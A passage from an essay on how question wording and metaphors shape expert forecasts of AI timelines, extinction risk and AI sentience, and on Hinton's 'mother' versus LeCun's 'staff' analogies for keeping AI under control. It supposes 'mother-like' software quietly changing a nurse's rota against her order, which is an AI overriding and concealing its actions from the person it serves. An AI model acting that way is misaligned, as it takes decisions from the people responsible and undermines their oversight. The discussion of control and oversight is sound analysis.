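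Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the difference. The questions differed in more than the words "task" and "occupation". Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations first predicted when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that would be among the last to go, so they probably had some difficult jobs in mind. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, the field that includes their own.

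Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, says the question about occupations requires economic deployment as well as capability, although the question's wording explicitly excludes deployment. If specialists can make that mistake while writing a review, hurried respondents could make it too. The phrase "full automation of labor" may make people think of offices without workers.

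Researchers also estimated how far their own area of AI had progressed towards human level since they started working in it. Extrapolating from these estimates gave a median of 19 years until that area reached human level, which is close to the 24 years for every task and far from the 93 years for every occupation. This is some evidence that the answer about tasks better reflects what researchers know, but it isn't conclusive, because the last area to reach human level will take longer than the typical one.

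The form of the question affected researchers' forecasts even when the definition of AI was the same. Half of the researchers estimated the probability that machines would reach a milestone within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The others estimated when that probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. For every task, the first group's forecast reached 50% after 34 years and the second group's after 17.

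The exact years also depend on the analysis, because analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Both steps involve judgment, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* These choices affect the size of the gaps but are unlikely to explain a difference of 69 years.

### Extinction and the word "control"

Researchers also gave different estimates of the risk of extinction depending on how the question was worded. In 2023, AI Impacts used three wordings to ask for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". All three appear in an earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024).

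| Cause in the question | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second estimate should not be higher than the first. Losing control of AI is only one way advances in AI could cause extinction, since someone could also use an obedient AI to design a deadly virus. People often make this kind of mistake when a question mentions a specific cause, because the cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

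The median doubles from 5% to 10%, but this exaggerates the difference because people tend to give round numbers, and a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the next. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, an effect size of about 0.13. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1 time in 100. In 2022, with about 150 people per question, the medians were also 5% and 10%, and the means differed by 4.8 points.

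In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace emphasises how similar the answers are, which is reasonable for the survey's main finding. The median answer to each question was at least a 5% chance of extinction or something comparable. So the wording hardly affects the conclusion that many researchers take the risk seriously, though it affects how large they say the risk is.

Non-experts can be far more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people saw the odds of some unlikely events as examples. Nobody knows whether AI researchers would react as strongly to such examples.

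Other wording changes make no visible difference. AI Impacts asked researchers how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and showed some of them a list of examples that also included work on bias. They gave almost the same answers as researchers whose list left out bias (*d* = −0.03). With 1,329 people in total, an effect much larger than *d* = 0.1 is unlikely.

### Forecasts of AI with feelings

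Dreksler and colleagues also used two forms of question to ask when AI systems would have subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive and feel. Their survey included 582 AI researchers as well as members of the public. Researchers who estimated probabilities for fixed dates gave a median of 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. Those who named a year for each probability chose 2050 for a 50% chance and 2100 for 90%.

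The forecasts for 2100 therefore look quite different, at 70% and 90%. But people who had to name a year could not answer "never", which may have made their forecasts earlier. In the AI Impacts survey, the same change in question format halved the forecast waiting time. When Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, as AI Impacts had done, the format did not significantly affect the median forecast (*p* = 0.88).

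All these results are effects of question wording, but none of the questions called AI a servant or a god, and they also differed in their instructions, time limits or causes. The results show that experts' estimates aren't fixed and depend on how the question is asked. A metaphor that reminds experts of losing control might also raise their estimates, but this is a guess.

AI Impacts could test whether metaphors shift experts' judgments by varying a question in its survey of AI researchers. The question summarises Russell's argument that advanced AI may carry out requests too literally, which he illustrates with the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas. In 2023, 54% of respondents called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. In a future survey, AI Impacts could show half the respondents the argument without the stories. If it asked as many people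 as answered a question about extinction, roughly 2,600, it would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.11 standard deviations, the average for political metaphors.

### A mother or a staff

Experts also use metaphors to persuade each other. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists two famous researchers' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton and 0% for Yann LeCun. The two researchers also describe the right relationship between people and advanced AI differently.

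At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton proposed that AI should relate to people as a mother does to her baby. He expected attempts to keep a more intelligent machine submissive to fail. He knew of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, a baby influencing its mother, so he wanted developers to give AI something like maternal instincts. LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, has compared future AI assistants to staff who may be smarter than their boss but still work under the boss's direction.

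The comparisons make different assumptions, which the table sets out along with evidence that would support them.

| | Mother and baby | Boss and staff |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI wants | The welfare of people, for their own sake | To complete the tasks people give it, within fixed limits |
| Who has the power | The AI, though people can influence it because it cares | The boss, who sets the tasks and can dismiss the staff |
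| Supporting evidence | AI systems go on protecting people when this conflicts with their other goals, even as they become more capable | AI systems stay within their limits when breaking them would help with a task, and people can check their work and stop them |

Hinton's example shows that a weaker being can influence a stronger one, but a baby's control over its mother is narrow. A baby can get its mother to feed it, but it can't choose where the family lives or stop her from leaving the house. If AI were like a mother, people might be safe without being in charge. The four in five Americans who told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a priority might not accept that arrangement.

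The comparison also doesn't provide a way to build such an AI. Evolution gave mothers their instincts, and a developer would need some other method. Maternal instincts don't guarantee kindness to everyone either, since parents often favour their own children over other people's. An AI that cared for its owner in this way might be dangerous to other people.

LeCun's comparison with a human staff has a different weakness. Employees follow instructions largely because they need their wages, fear dismissal and have to obey the law, and none of these reasons applies to software in the same way. Even with these incentives, some employees deceive their bosses, especially bosses who don't understand their work. LeCun proposes building AI that can only pursue the objectives people give it, subject to guardrails. If that works, the design will keep people in control, but the example of a human staff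 is little evidence that it will work.

If the head nurse ordered a rota that would leave the night shift dangerously short-staffed, software that resembled a mother would refuse, or quietly change the rota to protect the patients. Software that resembled a good employee would object, but would normally leave the decision to the nurse. People's preference between the two depends on whether they trust the software's judgment or the nurse's.

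The metaphors make the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun look larger than it is. LeCun replied that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of LeCun's own idea, and compared built-in guardrails to the instincts of animals and people. Both researchers want developers to build in motives that make AI safe. They disagree more about whether people should expect to stay in charge and how likely the effort is to fail.

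### Arguments from suggestive names

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in a 2024 essay that suggestive names can make people believe things about AI that nobody has shown. One such name is "reward". In reinforcement learning, a program scores an AI system's behaviour, and training uses the score to make some behaviour more likely. Calling the score a reward suggests that the system wants it. The system may come to want it, but the mathematics of training doesn't establish this.

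The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a similar complaint in the 1970s about programmers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood. The same test works on the mother comparison. "A system with maternal instincts will protect people" sounds almost self-evident. Without the metaphor, the claim is plainly a prediction that needs evidence, namely that a system developers have trained to act protectively will go on doing so when it is much more capable.

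Field's statement about "tools without their own goals or drives" has a similar flaw, since it combines a name ("tools") with a claim (that AIs lack their own goals). A survey could separate the two by asking some experts whether future AIs will be tools and others whether future AIs will have goals.

The usual reply is that people can't avoid analogies when they think about something unprecedented. In the LawAI review, Maas doubts that people could debate AI policy without any. "Agent" and "learning" are comparisons too, and a writer who avoided all such words would struggle to say anything about how future AI might behave. Maas points out that even a precise legal definition of AI can influence how people see the issue, because it determines which systems a law covers.

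Judges are less able than most people to avoid analogies, because extending an old law to a new case is easier than waiting for a new law. Government officials also use analogies when they discuss whether AI needs an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency or of CERN, the European physics laboratory. The atomic agency comparison suggests that AI is like a dangerous material that inspectors should track, while the CERN comparison suggests that it is like a scientific project that countries should share.

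Striking images don't always persuade governments, however. Maas describes research suggesting that emphasis on gruesome injuries helped the campaigns to ban blinding lasers and landmines, but did less for the campaign against "killer robots". These are case histories, so they can't show what governments would have done if campaigners had used other words. Researchers could test the effect of wording by giving judges or officials the same case file with different comparisons, such as "collage tool" and "art inspector" for an image generator, and asking for a provisional ruling.

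Turner's objection and the reply to it are compatible. People may need analogies to think of possibilities, but an analogy is poor evidence that a possibility is likely. Maas is too generous in writing that a metaphor can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable, because a metaphor can imply things that are false. If someone compares AI to staff and concludes that people can always dismiss it, an engineer can test that conclusion by checking whether the off-switch works.
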